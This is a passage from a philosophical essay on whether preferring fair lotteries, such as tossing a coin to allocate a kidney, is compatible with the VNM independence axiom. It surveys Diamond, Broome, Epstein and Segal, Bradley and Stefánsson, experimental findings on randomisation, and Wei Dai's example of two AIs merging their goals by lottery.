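An agent that is indifferent between the two patients may toss a coin just to break the tie. Such an agent obeys the VNM axioms. It would pay nothing to use the coin, and it would stop using it if one allocation became even slightly better. An agent that prefers fair chances would pay something to use the coin and, by continuity, would still toss it if giving the kidney to Bob brought a small enough extra benefit.

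Peitler gives two more reasons for tossing that are compatible with the axioms. The patients may feel better about a public toss, in which case their feelings are part of the outcome. A coin also stops a prejudiced doctor from choosing a favourite. Neither reason applies to an unbiased doctor who tosses the coin in secret. Peitler thinks fairness requires such a doctor only to give both patients equal consideration, and doubts that anyone would still give up rationality in order to toss the coin.

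### A function that rewards equal chances

Wei Dai suggested that a function representing fairness might have to take whole lotteries as inputs. A simple one will do for Ann and Bob. Let *p* be Ann's chance of the kidney and *q* Bob's, and let the benefit of a transplant be 1. The agent ranks lotteries by

*V* = expected total benefit + *λpq*,

where *λ* is a positive number that measures how much it cares about equal chances. If Ann gets the kidney outright, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so *V* = 1. A fair toss scores 1 + *λ*/4. A 60–40 draw comes between them at 1 + 0.24*λ*. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the score follows a curve that peaks at ½, whereas expected utility would follow a straight line.

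The size of *λ* determines how much the agent will give up for the toss. If *λ* is 0.4, the toss scores 1.1, and the agent would rather toss than choose outright even if tossing carried an 8% risk of ruining the kidney. If giving the kidney to Bob also benefits somebody else by 0.1, giving it to him outright scores 1.1 and the fair toss scores 1.15, but the best option is a weighted draw that gives Bob a 62.5% chance. As the benefit to the other person grows, Bob's chance in the best draw rises, and when that benefit reaches 0.4 the agent simply gives him the kidney.

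Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, show that functions of this kind follow from a short list of conditions. Like Harsanyi, they assume that each person obeys the VNM axioms and that the overall ranking is continuous, and they keep the Pareto conditions under which all of Harsanyi's weights can be positive. But they replace independence for the overall ranking with two other conditions:

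- Mixture symmetry: if two lotteries are equally good, swapping their probabilities in a mixture makes no difference. A draw that gives Ann a one in three chance and Bob two in three is as good as the reverse.
- Randomisation preference: if two lotteries are equally good overall, but one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, an even mixture is strictly better than either.

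Independence implies the first condition but contradicts the second. Epstein and Segal prove that a ranking meets all their conditions if and only if some quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents it. A quadratic function adds up multiples of the expected utilities, their squares and the products of pairs. The function must also rise with each person's expected utility, and when two different lists of expected utilities score equally, their average must score higher than either list.

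Part of the proof is easy to check. Swapping the probabilities *a* and 1 − *a* in a mixture of *L* and *M* changes the value of a quadratic function by (2*a* − 1) times the difference between the scores of *L* and *M*. When *L* and *M* are equally good, that difference is zero, so mixture symmetry holds.

If getting a transplant has a utility of 1 for a patient and going without has a utility of 0, the patients' expected utilities are *p* and *q*. *V* is then *p* + *q* + *λpq*, which is quadratic and meets the other requirements. One of Epstein and Segal's own examples is the square of the average expected utility minus a multiple of the variance in expected utility between people. Ann and Bob's average is ½ whether the doctor tosses a coin or chooses one of them. The variance is 0 if the doctor tosses and ¼ if the doctor chooses, so the toss scores higher.

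Another approach has the planner simply add up the patients' utilities, but makes those utilities sensitive to chances. If each of two patients values a half chance of a kidney at 0.6 of a kidney, tossing a coin gives a total of 1.2, while giving the kidney to one of them outright gives only 1. Bradley and Stefánsson favour a theory that allows this, which they call chance-sensitive utility. In their theory, the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery that produced it, so going from no chance to a half chance can be worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. They concede that the theory may permit too much without further constraints.

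### Do lotteries make an allocation fairer?

A function can represent a preference for fair chances without justifying it. The philosopher John Broome's justification, which *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) summarises, is based on people's claims. A person has a claim to a good when fairness is a reason to give it to them, for instance because they need or deserve it. The hospital cannot satisfy two equal claims to one kidney, but it can give both patients an equal chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". Broome also thinks it implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he proposes draws weighted by the strength of people's claims. *V* also leads to weighted draws, but it depends on benefits rather than claims.

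Judge Baldwin gave a similar reason in the American trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. According to Epstein and Segal, Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, because only something like a lot puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing". He added that drawing lots guards against partiality. A VNM agent could accept the reason about partiality, but the reason about equal footing is Diamond's, and it conflicts with the independence axiom.

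Stefánsson's argument for equal chances starts with two men who are alike in every way that matters except their chances of surviving the next year, which are 50% for Ahmed and two in three for Bogart. We can raise one man's chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever we help, but Ahmed seems to have the stronger claim because he is in more danger. *V* ranks helping Ahmed higher, since the product of their chances is 0.40 if we help him and about 0.38 if we help Bogart. Stefánsson's principle that we should favour the person with the lower chance also supports the coin toss, which lowers one patient's chance of rescue from 100% to 50% and raises the other's from zero to 50%. Someone who sees no reason to toss the coin might still want to help Ahmed, but would then have to explain why the two cases differ.

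The case for the independence axiom is that the coin will land only one way, and either way one patient gets the kidney. By assumption, it doesn't matter which. Harsanyi, replying to Diamond in 1975, denied that lotteries promote fairness. He also argued that even if chance did matter, the accidents of birth and life would already have supplied it. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Hardly anyone thinks redistributing people's genes at random would be an improvement.

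Epstein and Segal accept that the genetic lottery may already have given everyone an equal chance before birth, in which case a second draw would add nothing. They differ from Harsanyi only in thinking that some draw is desirable, whether it happens naturally or an official conducts it. This seems a sufficient reply to the example, but it means that a hospital could sometimes skip the coin toss and let an accident of the patients' histories decide.

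In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning argues against Broome's idea that a chance partly satisfies a claim. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food. We could give everyone a can opener first and then allocate the can, or we could allocate the can and an opener together. Under the first procedure, everyone has reason to want an opener, but the fact that the losers get openers too is no reason for anyone to prefer that procedure. Henning thinks chances may likewise matter only as steps towards getting the good being allocated.

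In a second example, a rescuer can save either you or one other person, but not both. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save whoever's name is already on a piece of paper, and you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Your chance of survival is 50% either way. If you count the chance the coin gives you as a further benefit, you count the same thing twice. Henning adds that if you lost the toss and the authorities then offered you a new draw at worse odds, you would hardly complain that they had taken away your earlier chance.

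These examples make it hard to see a chance as a consolation prize, but they don't refute every fair-chance preference. The term *λpq* in *V* depends on how Ann's and Bob's chances compare. An agent might care about that because it concerns how the agent treats them, even though it isn't a benefit to either of them. The piece of paper is still a problem for *V*. If the rescuer doesn't know whose name is on it either, using the paper and using the coin both give each person a probability of ½, so *V* has the same value for both procedures. A defender of Broome who thinks the coin is fairer needs an account of chance on which ignorance of a settled fact doesn't count as a chance.

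Henning also rejects two other defences, one based on fair procedure and one on what everyone affected would have reason to accept. Henning concludes only that nobody has shown that using lotteries is a duty, and does not object to using them when they make a hard decision easier.

### Do people choose to randomise?

*V* predicts that people will toss a coin when one option is slightly better than the other, and choose the better option when it is much better. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports experiments that found roughly this pattern. In one set, 323 participants read about an emergency service with one ambulance and two accidents. At each accident, a driver would become paraplegic without prompt treatment. When a second person at one accident would otherwise bruise an ankle, about half the participants tossed a coin. When that person would otherwise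 lose a finger, about 60% sent the ambulance there and about a third tossed a coin. When one of the drivers would otherwise lose a finger as well, nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver.

Participants who tossed a coin when a bruised ankle was at stake may have thought the injury too trivial to count and tossed only to break a tie. This explanation is less plausible for those who tossed a coin when a finger was at stake. Another 309 participants chose between two people in mortal danger, where saving one of them would also help a third person. When the help only spared the third person a mild headache, 65.4% tossed a coin, compared with 36.6% when the benefit was larger.

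In another experiment, 207 people decided where to shoot down a drone that would kill five civilians wherever it fell. When one of the two buildings it could hit had a beautiful garden, 54% chose to flip a coin, but when one was a landmark, 18% did. Over 91% in both versions said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims. So most of those who spared the landmark seem to have thought that the claims were equal but that a better result could outweigh fair chances.

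Economists have tested the same preference with real money. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) used games with lotteries to separate the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of an allocation, and concluded that the two are distinct but linked. They found similar patterns of acceptance and rejection whether the fair proposal available was an unbiased allocation or an unbiased random procedure.

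Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, ran an experiment in which unequal results were unavoidable. The 876 participants played in groups of three, where one member had to give €8 to one of the others and €2 to the other, knowing how both had answered five political questions. When the allocators had to choose outright and one recipient was politically closer to them, they gave that person the €8 in 25 of 28 groups.

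Other allocators could set the odds of a private lottery, and the recipients learned only who had won. When one recipient was politically closer to the allocator, almost half the allocators chose equal odds, and only 5 of 27 gave either recipient the €8 for certain. Since the recipients never saw the odds, the allocators could not have been trying to look fair to them. This is close to Peitler's secret toss, except that some allocators may have chosen equal odds to guard against their own bias. That explanation is weaker for the 14 groups in which neither recipient was closer, where about 70% of allocators also chose equal odds.

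A third version varied the price of a public random draw. Of 40 allocators, each given €5, 70% let the draw decide when it was free, 32.5% when it cost €0.50 and 20% when it cost €1. Nobody who wanted only to break a tie would have paid. Recipients could reward or punish the allocator afterwards, so some allocators may have paid to win goodwill. But allocators in comparable groups expected a random draw to bring them, on average, only about €0.25 more than choosing directly, which is less than either fee.

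These figures may also overstate how much the demand for equal chances fell. Another 22.5% of the allocators took the free draw and then gave the €8 to a different recipient at each of the two higher prices. Because the experimenters picked one of the three prices at random, this let these allocators randomise without paying.

Choosing to randomise isn't always evidence of a concern for fairness. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizeable fraction of people randomised in every kind of decision tested, even when one option was plainly better. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tried to separate a real preference for mixing from random error and from uncertainty about what one prefers. Less than 15% of the observations fitted a real preference for mixing. Some participants who tossed a coin for the ambulance may have been unsure where to send it.

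Schmidt and Trautmann asked allocators to rate the fairness of the process and the result separately, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), so these views don't have to be inferred from choices. When the allocator had chosen the payments outright, the average rating was 2.45 for the process and 2.43 for the result. When a computer had assigned them at random, the result still averaged only 2.84, but the process averaged 4.03, close to the neutral point of 4. The difference between the two process ratings may partly reflect disapproval of political favouritism, which was common when allocators chose.

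## Writing the fair procedure into the outcome

The parent who would rather toss a coin violates the independence axiom if her only outcomes are "Alice gets the sweet" and "Bob gets the sweet". But if an outcome is a whole history, it also includes what the parent did beforehand. A commenter on Nisan's post used this to answer Wei Dai's doubt about fairness, by splitting the two outcomes into four:

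- *A*₀: the parent simply gives Alice the sweet.
- *B*₀: the parent simply gives Bob the sweet.
- *A*₁: the parent tosses a coin and Alice wins.
- *B*₁: the parent tosses a coin and Bob wins.

Suppose *A*₀ and *B*₀ each have a utility of 10, and *A*₁ and *B*₁ each have 11. The toss leads to *A*₁ or *B*₁, so its expected utility is 11, higher than the utility of either outright gift. Its utility is still the average of the utilities of its possible results, as the VNM theorem requires. Diamond's contradiction does not arise, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts.

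The parent can now include fairness in her weighted sum. With a weight of 0.5 on promises, giving the sweet to Alice scored 10, giving it to Bob scored 11, and tossing a coin scored 10.5. Suppose a third value function, with weight *w*, scores 1 if she tosses a coin and 0 if she doesn't. The scores for giving the sweet directly to either child stay the same, but tossing scores 10.5 + *w*, so she should toss if *w* is above 0.5.

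Broome made the same reply to Diamond. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, we already distinguish getting something honestly from getting it dishonestly, and getting it through a fair procedure rather than an unfair one seems to be the same kind of distinction. Even a utilitarian could accept the reply by counting unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it.

### An outcome that records the chance

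The outcome has to record what chance each child had, not just that the parent tossed a coin. Otherwise, a toss of a weighted coin counts as a coin toss just as a fair one does. If *w* is 0.6, a fair toss scores 11.1, but tossing a coin that gives Bob the sweet 99% of the time scores 11.59, so the parent would prefer the almost rigged toss.

Let (Alice, *p*) be the outcome in which Alice gets the sweet after having had a chance *p* of getting it. Let (Bob, *p*) be the outcome in which Bob gets it after Alice had that chance. If the parent does not mind which child gets the sweet, both have the same utility, *f*(*p*). The draw leads to the first outcome with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected utility is

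*p* *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *f*(*p*) = *f*(*p*).

The VNM axioms put no restriction on *f*. If *f*(*p*) = 1 + *λp*(1 − *p*), the parent ranks draws as the function *V* did in the kidney case, and likes a fair toss best. If *f*(*p*) = (*p* − ½)², she likes a fair toss least. If *f* has its peak at 0.37, her favourite draw gives Alice a 37% chance. Any ranking of the draws that some *f* can represent is consistent with the axioms, so someone who saw only this ranking could never show that she violates the independence axiom.

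Decision theorists first worried about this when they considered redescribing Allais's example. People who turn down a certain prize and end up with nothing may regret their choice, so the redescription treats "nothing with regret" as a different and worse outcome than "nothing". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Raiffa's 1968 complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that if we can always reinterpret outcomes to fit the axioms, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints", so it can't be used to predict people's choices or to advise them.

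In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits expected utility theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and he thinks this is as it should be. He considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to predict demand, so they define utility over material goods, whereas philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, so they define it over everything an agent cares about. He also denies that describing outcomes as material goods is the default and that anyone who describes them differently is "redescribing" them.

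This is a good defence of using whole histories as outcomes, but it means that the axioms alone don't determine whether the parent should toss. The advice has to come from restrictions on *f*, which are based on a view about fairness. For instance, if the children have equal claims, swapping their chances should make no difference, so *f*(*p*) must equal *f*(1 − *p*). That rules out a single peak at 0.37. If *f* must also rise as the chances become more equal, a fair toss is best.

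### When two outcomes count as different

Other philosophers have looked for rules that would allow some redescriptions and forbid others. Baccelli and Mongin discuss three, using a classification by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Under each rule, two outcomes count as different if and only if they meet a condition:

- Justifiers: they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This is Broome's rule.
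- Actual preferences: the agent does prefer one to the other. Buchak draws this rule from the work of James Dreier.
- Properties: they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Buchak draws this one from Philip Pettit.

Under Broome's rule, the parent may distinguish *A*₁ from *A*₀ only if it is rational to care about fair chances. Broome thought that lotteries could be fair and Harsanyi denied it, so we have to settle their dispute before we can say whether the parent has violated the independence axiom.

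Dreier objects to Broome's rule because a preference someone could rationally have may not be the one they act on. If a doctor pays to toss a coin for the kidney but cares nothing about fairness, before or after the toss, the rule would still count the outcomes as different and so excuse what may be a real inconsistency. Schwarz objects to how the rule treats someone who prefers *x* to *y* although rationality requires indifference. Under the rule, this person violates expected utility theory by paying to get *x* instead of *y*. Schwarz thinks it makes more sense to say that the choice suits the person's desires and that the desire for *x* over *y* is irrational.

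The rule of actual preferences avoids both objections, but it requires us to find out what the agent prefers. Baccelli and Mongin separate two difficulties. The agent may not be able to draw the theorist's distinctions, and she may not rank the outcomes as the theorist supposes. Dreier suggests asking the agent. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this would work for Allais's lotteries, but it should work for the parent, who can probably say whether she would rather Alice won a toss than simply got the sweet. Asking is important because, if her preference for tossing were our only evidence for the distinction, we could excuse any other choice in the same way.

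Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is a separate one. The properties an agent wants are the reasons for its preferences, so the last two rules should lead to the same redescriptions. They favour going by actual preferences, and would use Broome's rule only when asking the agent is impractical or its reason is obvious.

### Incomplete, trivial and cut off from theory

None of the three rules addresses Baccelli and Mongin's main complaints. They argue that redescriptions are often incomplete and save the axioms only in a trivial sense, and that people who use them ignore theories economists have already developed for the same cases. They test these complaints on examples about manners, regret and unknown odds, but the complaints also apply to fairness.

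In Allais's original example, the prizes are in millions of francs, and we can picture the lotteries as drawing one of a hundred balls:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais would take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The usual redescription adds regret to the risky option in the first choice if ball 11 comes up. That redescription is incomplete because someone who took the safe 100 should also feel regret if one of the first ten balls comes up. Adding a bonus for fairness to the parent's toss is incomplete in the same way. A child who loses a toss may be more disappointed than one who never had a chance, and a child who never had a chance may resent having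 had none. Recording *p* shows how fair the draw was, but a full description would include these feelings too.

The charge of triviality is clearest in an example of Amartya Sen's. Someone choosing from three slices of cake politely takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest is not on offer. This violates a basic consistency condition, that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. If we redescribe the slices as "largest", "next-to-largest" and "smallest" on each plate, the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one, so the condition holds only because it doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin want more from an axiom, namely that it should imply the puzzling preferences given some of the person's other preferences.

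The redescription of the parent's toss does slightly better by this standard. Suppose the parent is indifferent between *A*₀ and *B*₀ and between *A*₁ and *B*₁, but prefers *A*₁ to *A*₀. Independence then implies that the toss, ½*A*₁ + ½*B*₁, is as good as *A*₁, so she must prefer it to both *A*₀ and *B*₀. But most of what needed explaining is already in the premise that it is better for Alice to win a toss than simply to get the sweet.

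Baccelli and Mongin test the link with existing theory by working out what regret would lead people to do. Under the minimax-regret rule, an agent compares its result on each ball with the best it could have had on that ball, and picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Both options in a choice pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so those balls cause no regret. The possible regrets are therefore the same in Allais's two choices, so the rule cannot explain why anyone would switch.

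A theory of disappointment can explain the switch. It compares each result with what the same lottery pays on average, which for the risky option is 139 in the first choice and 50 in the second. Getting nothing is therefore more disappointing in the first choice. But the theory violates the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we cannot both keep the principle and explain Allais's choices.

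We face a similar choice over fairness. Epstein and Segal's quadratic functions provide a developed theory of the preference for fair draws, but they violate independence for lotteries over who gets the kidney. If outcomes include the chances, the same ranking maximises the expectation of *f* and satisfies independence. But the theory's whole account of fairness is then in the shape of *f*, so satisfying the axiom this way adds little.

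Baccelli and Mongin are more favourable to a redescription of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. An urn contains one red ball and two others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities for the three colours fit both preferences. Some theories explain them by separating uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. They apply expected utility to each and link the two with a curved function. This redescribes the whole problem instead of just the outcomes, and it also changes the theory. Epstein and Segal's approach to fairness is comparable, since each patient maximises expected utility and a curved function combines the patients' utilities.

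Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, raise another problem, about lotteries that take place in stages. VNM theory treats these as single lotteries, so each of Allais's risky options is also an 11% chance of entering a second lottery, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Anyone who loses the second lottery has just missed 500, whichever choice they started from. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why that person should be disappointed in one case and not the other, because "bygones are bygones".

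Procedures with several stages also cause trouble for fairness. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin and gives Ann the kidney if it lands heads, but tosses again to choose between Ann and Bob if it lands tails. Ann's overall chance of getting the kidney is 75%. If outcomes include that chance and *λ* is 0.4, the procedure is worth *f*(0.75) = 1.075. If they include only the chance at the last stage, the procedure is worth 1.05, because it is equally likely to lead to an outright gift worth 1 or a fair toss worth 1.1. The axioms don't settle which of these chances outcomes should include.

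After any toss, the doctor is simply handing the kidney to somebody, so someone who cares about fair chances must hold that the earlier chance still matters. Bradley and Stefánsson consider whether this view leads to inconsistency over time.

### Outcomes that no act could guarantee

The VNM theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the set of outcomes, including lotteries that make one outcome certain. If (Bob, ½) is an outcome, the parent must therefore rank getting it for certain against every other lottery. But no act could guarantee that Bob wins a fair toss, because if he were certain to win, the toss wouldn't be fair. Nor could any act lead to (Alice, ½) with 90% probability and (Bob, ½) with 10%. For each value of *p*, the parent can bring about only one lottery between (Alice, *p*) and (Bob, *p*), the one in which Alice wins with probability *p*.

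This makes it hard to measure the utilities. We found the traveller's utility for Bangkok by offering it for certain against a gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but we can't offer the parent "Alice wins a fair toss" for certain. Her ranking of the draws shows only which values of *f* are higher than others. If *f*(1) is 1, for example, a preference for tossing fits *f*(½) = 1.1 and *f*(½) = 2 equally well. To learn more, we would have to assume something about how fairness combines with other goods, such as that a fairness term is added to the expected benefit, as in *V*.

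The parent might still be able to make the judgements the theorem requires. If preferences are judgements rather than choices, she can ask herself whether she would rather learn that Bob had won a fair toss or that he had been chosen because he was her favourite. It is less clear that she could form a view about a 90% chance of one result of a fair coin.

Broome noticed a form of this problem in Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) avoid it by starting from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents rank propositions by how much they would want them to be true. "Bob wins a fair toss" is a proposition, so the parent can rank it even though she can't guarantee it.

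Mongin and Baccelli point out that, in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences generally don't determine a unique set of probabilities, or values that are unique up to scale and zero point. This is a drawback because it makes the agent's beliefs and desires harder to separate than in Savage's theory.

### Why Nisan left the coin out of the world

Another commenter replied that Nisan could not have meant histories to include the agent's coin. In *A fungibility theorem*, an agent that randomly picks one of two policies is supposed to get the average of their scores on every value. On the parent's three values (happiness, promises and tossing a coin), the gifts score (10, 0, 0) and (6, 10, 0), which average to (8, 5, 0). But tossing a coin to choose between them scores (8, 5, 1), because the toss itself adds 1 to the third score. Nisan agreed, which is why the theorem treats the agent's coin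 as outside the world.

An agent can like coin tosses without breaking the proof, which still works if, for any mixture of two policies, some policy scores at least as well as their average on every value. Here the toss itself scores better than the average. But the proof can fail if the agent dislikes coin tosses. In the earlier example with options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a coin toss between the first two gave (5, 5), so (4, 4) was not Pareto-optimal. If tossing any coin instead reduced both scores to 0, (4, 4) would be Pareto-optimal but would maximise no weighted sum. The theorem would then be false for this agent without Nisan's exclusion.

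The exclusion does not show that people are wrong to care about how they decide, and it makes a strange distinction between coin tosses. Under it, the parent is allowed to value a referee's fair toss before a football match, because that coin is part of the world, but not her own toss. She is also not allowed to value deciding without prejudice for its own sake, since that too is a preference about her decision procedure.

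### What could have happened

Suppose we let the parent care about her own coin. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that we must then explain why the toss makes the result fair, not just label one outcome "fair" and give it a higher value. Their explanation is that the loser could have won.

Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, defends the general view behind this, that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened. In the kidney case, suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. We can compare two versions of this event:

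- If the coin had landed tails, Ann would have got the kidney.
- If the coin had landed tails, Bob would still have got the kidney.

Suppose the first version is worth 11 and the second 10, and the values are the same with Ann and Bob swapped. The toss then always leads to a result worth 11, and an outright gift always leads to one worth 10. These are the same numbers as in the version with four outcomes, but the difference between them now depends on a fact about the procedure, and no separate label is needed.

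The economist Paul Samuelson argued against letting such facts count. Only one of heads and tails can come up, so Samuelson thought that what would have happened on one should not "contaminate" the choice between results on the other. Bradley and Stefánsson find two assumptions here that others have run together:

- Ethical actualism: only what actually happens matters.
- Separability: the value of what would happen if the coin landed heads does not depend on what would happen if it landed tails.

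Someone could reject the first and accept the second, for instance by thinking it good that Ann would have won on tails, and equally good whatever happens on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson show that, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy both. They think rationality requires neither.

They object to separability partly because it requires facts about what would happen in different circumstances to be probabilistically independent. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If you learn that you would win by opening the left box, you can rationally infer that you would lose by opening the right one, so the two facts are not independent.

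The theory also covers Allais's choices, since winning nothing may be worse if you would certainly have won something by choosing differently. Bradley and Stefánsson see this as an advantage over Broome's approach, which has to add regret in one case and fairness in the other. They acknowledge that their account is partial, because it doesn't explain why unrealised possibilities should matter morally. It also doesn't rule out preferring that the loser never had a chance, since that preference can satisfy Jeffrey's axioms too.

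### Chances as goods

Bradley and Stefánsson's other theory, chance-sensitive utility, treats a chance of a kidney as something that can be good in itself. The value of a lottery *L* is

*p*₁*V*(*x*₁, *L*) + *p*₂*V*(*x*₂, *L*) + … + *p*ₙ*V*(*x*ₙ, *L*),

where *V*(*x*, *L*) is now the value of outcome *x* when it results from *L*. If the lottery makes no difference to the value of its outcomes, this is ordinary expected utility. The function *f*(*p*) is another special case, in which all that matters about the lottery is Alice's chance. The theory therefore permits as much as *f* does unless we restrict it.

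The main restriction Bradley and Stefánsson propose is that chances have decreasing marginal value, as money does for most people. A half chance of a kidney is then worth more than half as much as getting one for certain, so a planner who only wants to maximise total value will toss the coin.

The same restriction can explain Ellsberg's preferences, which gives it some support from outside the debate about fairness. Suppose that the urn is equally likely to contain two black balls, two yellow balls or one of each, and that the value of a chance of winning is the square root of the probability.

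| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | ⅓ | 0.58 |
| Black | 0, ⅓ or ⅔ | 0.46 |
| Black or yellow | ⅔ | 0.82 |
| Red or yellow | ⅓, ⅔ or 1 | 0.80 |

Betting on red ranks above betting on black, and betting on "black or yellow" ranks above betting on "red or yellow", which matches Ellsberg's preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object to a similar treatment by Bradley, in which each outcome records the chance of winning the bet. They think it is more natural to record the chance of drawing a ball of the colour that came up, given what was in the urn. If outcomes record that chance instead, Ellsberg's preferences violate the sure-thing principle again. So even here, whether redescribing the outcomes makes the preferences satisfy the principle depends on which chance the outcomes record.

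Some people may not value chances in this way. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a chance is good for people whether or not they want it, and that a planner who cares about equality can distribute chances equally even if their marginal value is constant. If that value decreases, the planner need not care about equality, as long as she does not favour inequality.

The theory doesn't solve Henning's problem of the name on a piece of paper, because Bradley and Stefánsson let any probability that should guide a decision count as a chance, including one that only reflects the evidence.

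Rank-dependent utility theory satisfies state dominance, so it cannot explain the planner's preference for the toss when applied to her own choices. It could still describe how the patients value their chances, but in its standard version a half chance of the prize is worth less than half as much as the prize. The toss then lowers the total benefit, so the planner will toss only if she is averse enough to inequality, and the theory does not explain why she should be.

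Buchak has argued that planners should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and should treat inequality with the same caution. This does not guarantee that the planner will prefer to toss. If she does not know the patients' attitudes to risk, she must also use the most cautious one to value their chances, so the toss gains nothing. If she does know them, she should use the patients' own attitudes, and it is then a matter of luck whether she is averse enough to inequality to toss.

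Another version of the theory gives extra weight to small probabilities and less to larger ones. Suppose a one in three chance of a kidney is worth 0.36 of a kidney, and a one in two chance is worth 0.45. A draw among three patients is then worth 1.08 and a draw between two is worth 0.9, while giving the kidney to one patient without a draw is worth 1. A planner who maximised the total would therefore hold a draw for three patients but not for two, which is hard to defend as a view about fairness.

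Chance-sensitive utility can also have the awkward consequence of favouring an unequal lottery when people value chances differently. Suppose a kidney is worth 1 to both Ann and Bob, but Ann values a chance *p* of getting it at √*p* and Bob values that chance at *p*. A fair toss gives a total of about 1.21, while giving Ann a 25% chance and Bob a 75% chance gives 1.25, so a planner who maximises the total should use the unequal draw. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that unequal draws can be best in such cases. They suggest that planners should generally treat people as equally averse to risk anyway, because planners often can't tell who values chances more and would otherwise encourage people to become less cautious.

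## Compromise by lottery among an agent's own values, and its consistency over time

An agent might want to give a fair chance to its own values, as well as to people such as children and patients. Suppose a student cares about both medicine and music but has time to become good at only one. If medicine scores slightly higher in her weighted sum, she should become a doctor and give up music. But she may feel that this neglects something she cares about almost as much, and prefer to flip a coin. That preference violates the independence axiom, as the government's does in Diamond's example.

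Broome's argument from claims gives the student little reason to compromise. A value has no claim to anything, so she wrongs nobody by giving up music. She may have a better reason to compromise if her values are like agents that have to bargain with one another.

### Two AIs and one universe

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list, Wei Dai suggested that two AIs that wanted to cooperate might do better to merge than to trade. They would create a third AI to pursue both their goals, which would save the resources they would otherwise spend on bargaining and enforcing contracts. A later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), describes a case in which the two AIs would not agree to give the new AI the obvious utility function, a weighted sum of their own.

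Consider two AIs. One has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe ends up as paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. Suppose a merged AI would give the two goals equal weight, and would have a 90% chance of making enough paperclips if it tried, or a 91% chance of making enough staples. It would maximise its expected utility by pursuing staples alone. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge. If a coin toss chose the goal instead, the paperclip AI would have a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 45.5%, and both could accept that.

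The lottery odds each AI would accept depend on what it could get without merging. In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Wei Dai described a version in which each AI would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. If a merged AI were certain to achieve whichever goal it pursued, both would gain from any lottery that gave each more than a 30% chance. Two equally strong AIs would probably settle on 50% each.

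On a graph of the two AIs' expected utilities, the Pareto frontier is then a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the point they want is (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, every point on the line has the same weighted sum. With any other weights, one of the ends has the highest sum. So no weights make the midpoint the only maximum. The Armstrong–Nisan theorem still holds, because (0.5, 0.5) maximises the equally weighted sum, but an AI that maximised that sum would be just as content to make only paperclips. Wei Dai concluded that when fairness requires a point on a "flat part of the Pareto frontier", the preference for it is not VNM-rational.

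The frontier is flat because the goals are all or nothing. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of its share of the universe, an equal split would give each a utility of about 0.71. A merged AI with equal weights would choose this split without tossing a coin, because it gives a higher total utility than any other division. Another participant in the discussion thought that people, given time to reflect and learn, would not have values that made compromise impossible, and did not mind if agents with such values lost out.

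Wei Dai replied that anyone able to shut down the project must not expect to lose from it. It isn't enough that people can't yet tell who will lose, because if they could find out by studying the AI's design, they might do so and then try to stop the project if the design went against them.

### Toss the coin first

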